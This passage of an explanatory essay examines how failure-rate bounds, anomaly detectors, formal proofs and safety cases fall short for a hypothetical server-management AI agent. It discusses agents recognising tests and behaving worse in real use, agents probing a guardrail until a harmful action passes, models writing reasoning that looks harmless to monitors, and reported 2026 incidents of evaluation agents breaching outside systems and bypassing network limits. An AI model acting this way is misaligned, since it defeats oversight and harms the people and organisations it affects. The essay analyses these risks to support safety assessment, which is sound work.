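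However, the judge had recorded many of the problems. Across 220 conversations it wrote 114 notes about faulty carts or confirmations, and scored 113 of them under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores. It used only crashes, missing replies and some fixed checks, so none of the notes led it to fail a conversation. The figures are therefore better evidence of how a company can fail to use a judge's warnings than of what a judge can recognise. They also come from a company's own account of its product, and they leave out any harm that the human reviewers missed.

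Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual correction for missed failures doesn't help when a gate flags nothing. If there are no false alarms, one can normally estimate the true failure rate by dividing the flagged rate by the gate's detection rate, $q$. When the flagged rate is zero, that estimate is zero for any positive $q$. The company could still get an upper bound on the true failure rate by dividing an upper bound on the flagged rate by a positive lower bound on $q$, but catching 0 of 23 defects doesn't give it a positive lower bound.

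Specialised safety filters also miss many failures. On social media content, the filters that *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested caught an average of 48% of the unsafe examples. At that detection rate, an upper bound on the failure rate based on seeing no failures would roughly double. When an adversary is involved, a flagged output may not be a real failure either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with human verdicts on 6,442 outputs from adversarial tests and found the judges only slightly better than chance.

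LLM judges can also disagree about what counts as harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges rate the same answers in several languages and wordings. The judges were fairly consistent about violence and crime, but much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, rated most of the answers in this second group unsafe because, it said, a language model shouldn't be giving such advice. The study had no correct ratings to compare with, so it measures how often the judges agree, not how often they miss harm. Still, two companies could test the same agent against "does nothing harmful" with different judges and publish very different bounds.

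### Counting kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet

Suppose now that the assessors recognise every failure. They find 40 failures in 10,000 sessions with the server agent and sort them by kind. Twelve of these failures are each the only one of their kind. The company wants to know the *missing mass*, the probability that a kind of failure it has never seen will occur in the next session.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $K_1$, divided by the number of sessions:

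$$\frac{K_1}{n} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.0012.$$

This works because, if we shuffle the 10,000 sessions, the last one has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of the twelve whose kind of failure appears in no other session. The next real session has almost the same chance of showing a kind not seen before. At 500 tasks a day, the company should therefore expect a new kind of failure in a little under two days. Since 12 of the 40 failures were each the only one of their kind, it should also expect about three in ten of its next failures to be of a new kind.

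The estimate could be too low. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates a published bound on the missing mass $M$, which holds for any distribution:

$$\Pr\big[M \ge \mathbb{E}[M] + \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 sessions and a 5% chance of error, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.017. So even if the estimate of 0.0012 matched the average missing mass exactly, the upper bound would be about 0.0185, or about 15 times the estimate. The estimate also has its own sampling error. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error from each source and use a standard inequality for the second, the upper bound is about 0.048, or 40 times the estimate.

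These bounds are wide because they must also hold for distributions in which many sessions show something new. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the worst-case squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is about $0.61/n$, or a typical error of 0.008 here. The company is unlikely to be near the worst case, because 9,960 of its sessions are of one kind, "no failure". If the count of twelve varies as counts of rare events usually do, its standard error is about 3.5, or 0.00035 on the estimate. That smaller error depends on a judgement about the distribution, so it is not guaranteed. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of missing mass is consistent for every distribution, so some assumption is unavoidable.

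The company can get a tighter guarantee by bounding the total failure rate, without separating failures into kinds. With 40 failures in 10,000 sessions, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.0052 on the rate of all failures that the assessors would recognise, including new kinds. The missing mass can't exceed this total rate, so the same bound applies to it and is far tighter than 0.0185 or 0.048.

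Neither the bound nor the estimate measures severity. All 40 failures may have been misnamed files, while the first failure of a new kind may be the loss of the whole database. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that missing mass also doesn't distinguish many extremely rare kinds from a single, moderately common one. The company might well want to know which it has, because it could hope to find and fix the moderately common one.

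A simple calculation helps with this. If there are $k$ possible kinds of failure, then with 95% confidence every kind that hasn't appeared has a probability of at most

$$\frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{n}.$$

With 10,000 sessions, this is about 0.0008 for 100 kinds and still only 0.0024 for a billion. The calculation requires an upper limit on the number of kinds, but not their names.

Somebody must also decide what counts as a kind. If the assessors classify failures by the exact commands involved, all 40 may be unique, and the Good–Turing estimate rises to 0.004. If they distinguish only lost data from leaked data, and have seen each more than once, it falls to zero. Both estimates would come from the same sessions. (The method also assumes that each session shows one kind at most. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) gives a version that would suit sessions with several kinds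 of failure at once.)

For these reasons, Good–Turing is probably more useful for planning tests than for certifying a system. Ecologists commonly use related measures to decide when to stop looking for new species. A maker of self-driving cars could similarly record the types of hazard met on each test trip and keep testing as long as new types turned up often. The estimate would apply only to trips like those tested.

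These figures include only the failures that assessors notice. A session with an unnoticed leak is counted among the 9,960 successes, so it affects neither $K_1$ nor the number of failures. If assessors notice only one unlisted harm in ten, the bound of 0.0052 becomes 0.052 for unlisted harm.

### Looking for unusual causes inside the model

An assessor who can't recognise a harm from its results might still detect it if the model produced it in an unusual way. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed this approach in 2022 under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Developers collect runs in which they trust the model's behaviour, then flag any later run in which the model's internal processing looks different. They don't have to understand that processing in full or guess in advance what might trigger bad behaviour.

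Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models they had trained to have two modes. When a prompt named Alice or one of a set of similar characters, the model answered correctly. When it named Bob or a character similar to him, the model used a faulty rule of thumb. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions in the Alice mode, then had to identify the Bob mode on harder questions with names that weren't in their training data. The researchers varied the names because, with only two, a detector could succeed just by checking whether the prompt mentioned Alice.

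Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. On average the detectors did clearly better than chance, and some did very well on arithmetic, but none worked for every model and task. With one of the two models, Llama 3.1 8B, average scores on non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test cases did somewhat better, but that is less useful when a failure must be caught the first time it happens. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

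More recent results are better. Most detectors look for unusual activations, but an attacker can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this weakness by making many small random changes to the model's weights. If a new case relies on the same mechanism as the trusted cases, the changes should affect the model's performance on both in similar ways, so if the effects are only weakly correlated, the new case probably relies on something else. The reasoning is that a hidden mechanism has to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so it tends to depend on combinations of weights that ordinary behaviour doesn't need.

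They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. On image models, the method scored 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, against 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked triggered cases above normal ones at least 98% of the time, even when the attacker had disguised the activations. Early evidence from image models suggests that it can also detect manipulated images and images unlike those in training.

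Even a detector with a score of 0.98 leaves reviewers a lot of work. It might catch 93% of anomalous sessions while flagging 7% of normal ones. If 10 sessions in 10,000 were anomalous, reviewers would have to read about 700 normal sessions to find nine of the anomalous ones, though that is still far fewer than all 10,000. But researchers measured these detection rates on faults they had planted, and a company can't assume the same rate for a failure that arose by accident.

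A detector of unusual processing can also flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones. If the server agent edits the clean-up script for the first time, the detector may well flag the session, and a reviewer can then ask what the script will delete. But it may also flag an agent that has found a clever, harmless way to free disk space. The emailed records are harder to catch, because an agent that sends files to auditors every week may send one to an impostor by exactly the same internal process, leaving no anomaly to find.

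## Whether the assumptions behind a guarantee hold in use

Even if the company's assessors notice every failure, its guarantee still depends on the assumptions in A, including that the administrators described the servers accurately and that future tasks will resemble the tested ones. Formally verified software provides good evidence on whether such assumptions hold in practice, because researchers have looked for bugs in programs that the developers had proved correct.

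### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that clients will see the data change in a consistent order. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing test cases and imitating faults that real networks and disks produce, such as duplicated messages and interrupted writes.

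| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk) | 11 | Verdi cut off its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program was correct |

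Most of the shim-layer bugs came from conditions that hadn't been modelled. Chapar's developers, for instance, had assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. One of them was in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. The code ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

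The IronFleet specification left out a possible harm. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered version still passed verification. A bank running it could have made the same payment twice. The developers agreed that the specification didn't cover this but didn't consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the property they had set out to prove didn't include handling duplicates.

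However, Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols themselves and found none. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Of 555 sampled bugs that users and developers reported in four unverified systems over one year, 12 were protocol errors, and each system had at least one. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the verified systems were research prototypes and the unverified ones were much larger products with many users.

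In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. The researchers generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams.

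One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose optimisation stages come with a machine-checked proof. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its unverified front end that made it silently mistranslate programs. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. But after about six years of processor time they had found no errors in the verified middle stages, where every other compiler had some. (Their random programs contained no text strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the result doesn't extend to programs that use these.)

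Supporters of proof can fairly claim that it prevented errors nobody had listed. CompCert's developers had no list of the optimisation bugs that Yang and colleagues later found in other compilers. This works because, as Fonseca and colleagues explain, a verified component can violate its specification only if the developers make both a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or tools that hides it.

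Sceptics can reply that the proofs did not reveal the other bugs, some of which destroyed data. Still, these bugs occurred in interface components that typically total only a few hundred lines, so developers can test them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for this purpose that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For the server agent, this suggests proving the permission layer correct and then testing how it behaves when the database restarts or a message arrives twice. But neither study involved a learned component, so neither shows that anyone could write a sound description of one.

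### Proofs about an idealised network

Most neural-network verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds its results at each step, and its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that a verifier that doesn't account for rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

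Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier's result can be correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong for the deployed network, even if the verifier handles rounding in its own calculations correctly. They also built networks that misled every verifier they tested.

How much rounding error matters depends on who supplied the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a formally verified certifier. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, he found no false certificate for any test image at the standard distances. On versions he deliberately altered, he found that between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates were false, and his search may have missed others. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals, so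 an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. A company that trains its own network is therefore at less risk from rounding errors than one that accepts a network from a stranger. Murray also offers a certifier that allows for rounding and rejects every certificate he had shown to be false, with only a small loss of certified accuracy on all but one of the models.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, so any proof of safety in those cases had to be false. Three of the four well-known verifiers they tested produced false proofs, but only on a few of the networks. Two of the three relied on the same software library, whose developers had assumed that two settings of a network layer were always equal.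 When the settings differed, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. The developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence when they share code.

In the annual competition described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. A verifier therefore benefits from answering only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. But when verifiers disagree, the organisers accept the claim of safety unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unpenalised if nobody finds a counterexample. For the 2026 competition, the organisers fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline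 cases the verdict can still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic.

A true certificate can also mislead. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that an attacker can alter an image so that the network mislabels it and issues a strong certificate for the wrong label. The alteration exceeds the certified distance, but people don't notice much difference. The certificate is still correct about images near the altered one, but a user could easily take it to mean that nobody has altered the image.

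### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Guarantees from data assume that future cases will be like past ones, though they don't need a model of the network's arithmetic. Many conformal methods predict a range of values or a set of labels and guarantee *coverage*, which is how often the prediction includes the right answer. If the calibration cases and the new case aren't exchangeable, the guarantee weakens according to how different they are.

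The *total variation distance* $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Including the right answer is an event, so for a method with target coverage $1-\alpha$,

$$\text{coverage in use} \ge 1 - \alpha - d.$$

The same reasoning applies to the server agent's guardrail. Suppose the company calibrated it to let through harmful actions in at most 1% of cases. If 5% of proposed actions are now of a kind that never came up during calibration, and the rest are as before, the rate could rise to about 6%. The company can't calculate $d$ in advance unless it knows what users will ask for.

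*C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal methods in training language models, gives a bound of this kind. With a target of 88%, the measured coverage of a model calibrated on school mathematics stayed above the lower bound even on much harder science questions. This is consistent with the theorem, but coverage could still have been well below 88%. If $d$ were 0.6, the lower bound would be 28%, and coverage of 40% would satisfy it.

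*SteelAgent* (2026) describes a system that predicts the strength of steel as a range, which is meant to include the measured strength 90% of the time. On data from a source that the researchers had held out entirely, the ranges included it only 37.6% of the time. In tests with other kinds of held-out data, the figure was as high as 91.0%. The average width of the ranges varied much less, from 357 to 412 megapascals, so users would have had little warning from the ranges that so many were wrong.

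*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) compares five models for predicting chronic kidney disease. On patients from the original dataset, four of the five met their 90% coverage target and the fifth reached 80.3%. On a demonstration dataset from another hospital, coverage fell to between 20.6% and 24.7%. Each patient either has the disease or doesn't, so choosing a label by coin toss would have achieved 50%. The paper attributes the drop to the difference between the two groups of patients, "not a failure of the conformal method itself". This fairly defends the theorem, but it wouldn't help a doctor who had relied on the 90% figure.

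Some changes do less damage. *KMM-CP* (2026) reports how far coverage was from its target on datasets of molecules, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%. When the test molecules were a random sample, the average gap was 1.2 percentage points on one dataset and 3.5 on another. When they differed in structure from the calibration molecules, it was 8.4 points on the first and 45.8 on the second. A company that knows only that its users have changed can't tell which of these gaps to expect.

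One remedy is to weight the calibration cases so that they resemble the new ones. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in calibration and $q(x)$ in use, its weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose the company calibrated its guardrail on 900 actions on the old storage system and 100 on the new one. The guardrail let through one harmful action on the old system and eight on the new, or 0.9% overall. If half of all actions are now on the new system, each old case gets a weight of about 0.56 and each new case a weight of 5. The weighted rate is about 4.1%, so the company would need a stricter guardrail to meet a 1% limit. The estimate is also less precise, because 1,000 cases with such unequal weights carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

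This correction requires the company to know or estimate the weights. Calibration must also have included every kind of case that occurs in use, because weighting cannot make up for having no actions on the new system. Finally, the same input must carry the same risk as before. If the company describes an input by its command but not its storage system, the archive command looks the same before and after the change, so it gets the same weight even though its effect has changed from harmless to destructive.

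If there are no assessed cases from the new setting, the company can have a model label new cases and calibrate on those labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive lower bounds on coverage for this approach, assuming that the change in the data is limited. In their experiments on images, the approach reduced the loss of coverage but made the predicted sets of labels larger. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be blocking more harmless actions.

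The company can also check outcomes during use and recalibrate when too many go wrong. *SteelAgent* suggests monitoring coverage this way, but notes that a shortfall doesn't show what has changed. Outcomes also take time to arrive. On the new storage system, the agent would handle about 15,000 more tasks before the first archived records disappeared.

### Agents that can tell a test from real use

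Unlike a steel sample, a language model might behave differently because somebody is measuring it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over a single experimental OpenAI training run. This rate doesn't measure how well the model could tell tests from real use, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or suspect a test when there isn't one.

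The problem for a guarantee is easiest to see from the distance $d$. If someone sees a session that is equally likely to come from a test or from real use, the highest possible chance of guessing correctly is

$$\frac{1+d}{2}.$$

If the agent can guess correctly 95% of the time, $d$ must be at least 0.9. Even if the agent never fails in a test, the inequality then allows it to fail in 90% of real tasks. It may not fail at all, but the test can't rule out a 90% failure rate. The agent could fail more often in real tasks without having a secret plan, for example because it learned in training to take more care with tasks that look like graded exercises.

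How much the bound weakens depends on which tests the agent recognises. Let $r$ be the share of test tasks that it recognises, $p_t$ its failure rate on those, and $p_u$ its failure rate on tasks it takes to be real. The testers then see failures at a rate of

$$r\,p_t + (1-r)\,p_u.$$

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without failing, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate, and that it never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 20.6% of the tasks, the bound on $p_u$, its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test, is still about 0.13%. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 10%.

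Recognition is unlikely to be random, though. Testers often write tasks that give the agent an obvious opportunity to do something terrible, and these may be the easiest to spot as tests. Suppose a fifth of all tasks offer a chance to wipe the database, and the agent recognises exactly those tasks as tests during an evaluation. It could pass all 3,000 tasks and then wipe the database every time it got a real chance, on 20% of tasks. A recognition rate of about 20% could therefore be nearly harmless or make the test worthless, depending on which tasks the agent recognises.

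More test tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because the agent would recognise those too. The company could build its tests from recorded customer requests, which should be harder to tell apart from live ones. It could also treat the agent's first month of work as the test, with assessors checking each result, but failures would then have real consequences, as they do when self-driving cars are tested on public roads. A proof about the permission layer avoids the problem of recognisable tests, because the layer blocks a delete command whether or not the agent recognises a test.

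### Evaluations that reached real systems

Testing an agent on dangerous tasks also requires isolation, so that the agent's actions affect only the test. In 2026 the assumption that tests were isolated proved false at two leading AI companies.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

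On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company had misconfigured those evaluations, and software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke the assumption that test runs are independent. A tester who treated each of the 1,200 agents as a separate trial would calculate a failure rate of about 58%. But the agents were communicating, so this may have been closer to one large failure than to 700 small ones. The same mistake could make a system look safe. If no agent had joined an attack, the zero-failure rule would have given an upper bound of 0.25% on the failure rate, even though a single message on the shared board might have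 changed what hundreds of them did.

The rate may not carry over to ordinary use either. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent that looks after a company's servers usually has no scorer to investigate, so this reason for an attack might not arise, but the agent could have other reasons that never came up in the evaluation. The incident shows that such agents *can* attack an outside organisation together, which refutes a claim that they can't, but it gives little idea of how often they would.

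Advocates of proof can point out that neither company is known to have had a proof of isolation. Formal methods also suit the problem of checking whether a network is closed, because an administrator can list its connections and permissions. But in a misconfigured evaluation, as with the access token at PocketOS, the actual settings differ from the intended ones. A proof would have had to use the actual settings, and someone would have had to redo it whenever those settings changed.

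Finding one such failure doesn't ensure that the next environment is secure. OpenAI said that an agent in a training run got past network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). That was two months after OpenAI had traced the July attack to its own agents. The server company can reduce its dependence on isolation by keeping every working credential for its real database out of the test copy. An agent that escaped the copy would then still need to obtain a credential before it could delete a customer's records.

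## Whether a correct estimate makes a system safe

The company's server agent can still be dangerous even if the assumptions hold, the assessors miss nothing, and every figure the company has for the agent is correct. A failure rate is an average over some set of actions, and the agent chooses which actions to propose. The rate also leaves out how often the agent will act and how much damage a single failure can do.

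### An agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes

At some point in a task, the agent could propose any of 1,000 actions, and 10 of them are harmful. The guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions. If the agent proposes one action at random, the chance that it is harmful and gets through is

$$\frac{10}{1000} \times 0.01 = 0.0001.$$

Now suppose the agent prefers the harmful actions, perhaps because they finish the job faster, and proposes them one after another until the guardrail lets one through. If the guardrail's misses are independent, the chance that the agent succeeds is

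$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096.$$

The guardrail still misses exactly 1% of harmful actions, but harm is now about 956 times more likely. If the agent had 100 harmful actions to try, at least one would get past the guardrail 63% of the time.

The agent's chance of success depends on whether the guardrail's failures are independent. If a single blind spot covers all ten actions or none of them, trying all ten leaves that chance at 1%. But an agent that finds a lasting blind spot can use it again every day.

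Selection can also mislead a company whose agent does not seek harm. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 plans that each carry a true risk of 1%. The risk estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate will typically be about 40 times too low, so the company will see a risk of about 0.024% when the true risk is 1%.

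When Angell and colleagues sampled Olmo-3-7B repeatedly, the number of requests that got a harmful answer rose from one to 56 out of 313. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. None of these models was searching for gaps in a guardrail, so the figures measure what a user could get by repeating a request. An agent that learned from each refusal might need far fewer attempts.

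Training can also search out a grader's mistakes, because reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever the grader approves its work, including when it approves by mistake. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, which recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks harmless to whoever monitors it later. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open problem to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the Bayesian guardrail's risk estimator.

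Some guarantees still hold under selection. If engineers have proved that no permitted action deletes customer records, that remains true however long the agent searches. The cautious Bayesian bound also holds, if its assumptions do. A bound from random test tasks is not guaranteed to hold unless the testers let the agent search as hard as it will in use. OpenAI tests its containment in a similar way. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should be isolated from. These tests reveal only the gaps that those teams can find, and a later model may be better at finding them.

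The company can also limit the number of attempts. If the guardrail ends the session at the first blocked action, an agent that opens with a harmful proposal succeeds 1% of the time instead of 9.6%, and in the other 99% the company gets a warning. But a guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions would interrupt an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day about 100 times daily.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi argues that AI companies should count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. If a guardrail misses 1% of an agent's harmful actions, it blocks about 99 attempts for every one that gets through, so a company that records only the successful attempts discards nearly all its evidence.

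### Scale and severity

Angell and colleagues point out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a bound of one harmful answer in a million allows an average of 1,000 a day. For the server agent, which handles 500 tasks a day, the same bound would allow an average of one failure about every five and a half years.

A system that answers a billion queries a day would need a harmful-answer rate below about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ to average no more than one harmful answer a year. To show this by plain sampling, testers would need about 1.1 trillion answers, all of them harmless, which is three years of the system's full traffic.

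An average also doesn't show how failures cluster. An average of a thousand failures a day could mean roughly a thousand every day, or none for most of a year and 365,000 on the day after a faulty update. In the second case, a company would have a perfect record up to the day of the update. Bloomfield and Rushby include the distribution of updates among the risks of running AI as a global service, and mention the CrowdStrike crash as a reminder.

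A failure rate doesn't measure damage either. If failure $i$ has probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$, then

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i c_i \le \varepsilon \, c_{\max},$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the total failure probability and $c_{\max}$ is the cost of the worst failure. If nobody can put a limit on $c_{\max}$, a bound on $\varepsilon$ puts no limit on the loss. Suppose one agent misnames a file once in 1,000 tasks, at a cost of £10, and another loses the database once in 100,000 tasks, at a cost of £5 million. The second agent fails a hundred times less often, but its expected cost is £50 a task against a penny for the first.

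Bloomfield and Rushby would also ask whether the company can recover. Some losses are tolerable because they are reversible, while others, such as the loss of secret information, are permanent. The company can restore deleted records if it has a good backup, but it can't make an outsider forget records that the agent has emailed. So it might reasonably accept a higher rate of deletions than of leaks, but it should then put some effort into testing its backups.

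How low a failure rate has to be is a social question as well as a technical one. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, people have judged deaths caused by autonomous vehicles to be a hundred times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an autonomous car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than a human driver. If it had to be a hundred times safer, it would need 27.5 billion. Minor harms can also become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale, and no statistical estimate can determine how many distressing conversations with a chatbot are as bad as one injury at a chemical plant.

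### Adding up the whole risk

Let $H$ be the event that the agent harms somebody during the next year, $V$ the event that it violates the specification, and $A$ the event that every assumption behind the guarantee holds. If harm occurs, then either an assumption failed, or the assumptions held and the agent violated the specification, or the assumptions held and the harm was one that the specification doesn't count. The probability of harm is therefore at most the sum of the three:

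$$\Pr[H] \;\le\; \underbrace{\Pr[V \text{ and } A]}_{\text{proved violation bound}} + \underbrace{\Pr[\text{not } A]}_{\text{an assumption fails}} + \underbrace{\Pr[H \text{ and } A \text{ and not } V]}_{\text{unlisted harm}}.$$

Suppose the proof limits the probability of a violation to 0.000001, an assumption fails with probability 0.01, and the probability of unlisted harm is $u$. The total is 0.010001 + $u$. Making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the total to 0.010000001 + $u$, an improvement of at most about a hundredth of one per cent. Halving the chance that an assumption fails lowers the total by 0.005.

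All three terms must cover the same period to be comparable. If the proof allows one violation in a million *tasks* and the agent performs 182,500 tasks a year, the first term is about 0.18, which is 18 times the chance of a failed assumption. The company should then improve the proof first.

The sum is also an overestimate, because it counts every failed assumption as harmful. If only one failure in ten leads to harm, the middle term falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A company can therefore reduce this term without making its assumptions more reliable, for instance by keeping a backup that the agent can't alter.

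Nobody has a dependable way to estimate $u$. The missing mass covers only failures that an assessor would notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why setting $u$ to zero would be unwise. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw novel failures that its existing evaluations hadn't captured, so it paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Some of these failures may have been new routes to outcomes that OpenAI already counted as failures, and those wouldn't belong in $u$. But the figures from the old evaluations, however accurate, would still have left them out.

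A similar calculation applies to confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety assessment to judge both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are. Suppose the assessors are 95% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, but know nothing about its failure rate if they are wrong. Since it could then be certain to fail, they can claim only that the probability of failure in the next hour is at most about 5%. Almost all of that 5% comes from their doubt about the estimate, not from the estimated failure rate.

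They can do better if they also have a view about how wrong they might be. If they are 99.9% sure that the rate is at least below one in 10,000, the worst case becomes

$$0.95 \times 10^{-9} + 0.049 \times 10^{-4} + 0.001 \times 1 \approx 0.001.$$

Bloomfield and Rushby mention a method of this kind, the "chain of confidence", in which one asks how wrong each judgement could be, and then how wrong that answer could be. In this example, a weak claim held with great confidence is far more useful than a stronger version of the original claim.

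Aviation offers some evidence about which term is largest. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace such accidents to requirements that didn't cover every hazard. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor triggering MCAS, a flight-control function, so a proof that the software met its requirements wouldn't have helped.

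This record supports the sceptics, but it may not apply to learned systems. Aircraft makers got the first term close to zero through slow, expensive reviews and tests of software that they understood. Nobody understands a language model that well, so the first term could easily be the largest of the three for the server agent. A proof that reduced it would then be valuable.

### A guarantee as one item in a safety case

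Engineers in nuclear power and rail write a *safety case* rather than rely on a single estimate to decide whether a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A proof or a test result is one item of evidence in that argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible evidence into seven families, including formal methods, expert judgement and data from operation.

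A small safety case for the server agent might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't delete the customer database | Proof about the permission layer | Someone may have changed the permissions since the proof |
| The agent rarely does anything a reviewer would call harmful | 3,000 clean test tasks | The agent may recognise tests |
| The company can restore lost records within a day | Monthly trial of the backup | The agent may be able to reach the backup |
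| The company has found the important hazards | Hazard analysis, incidents at other firms | Nobody may have thought of leaks |

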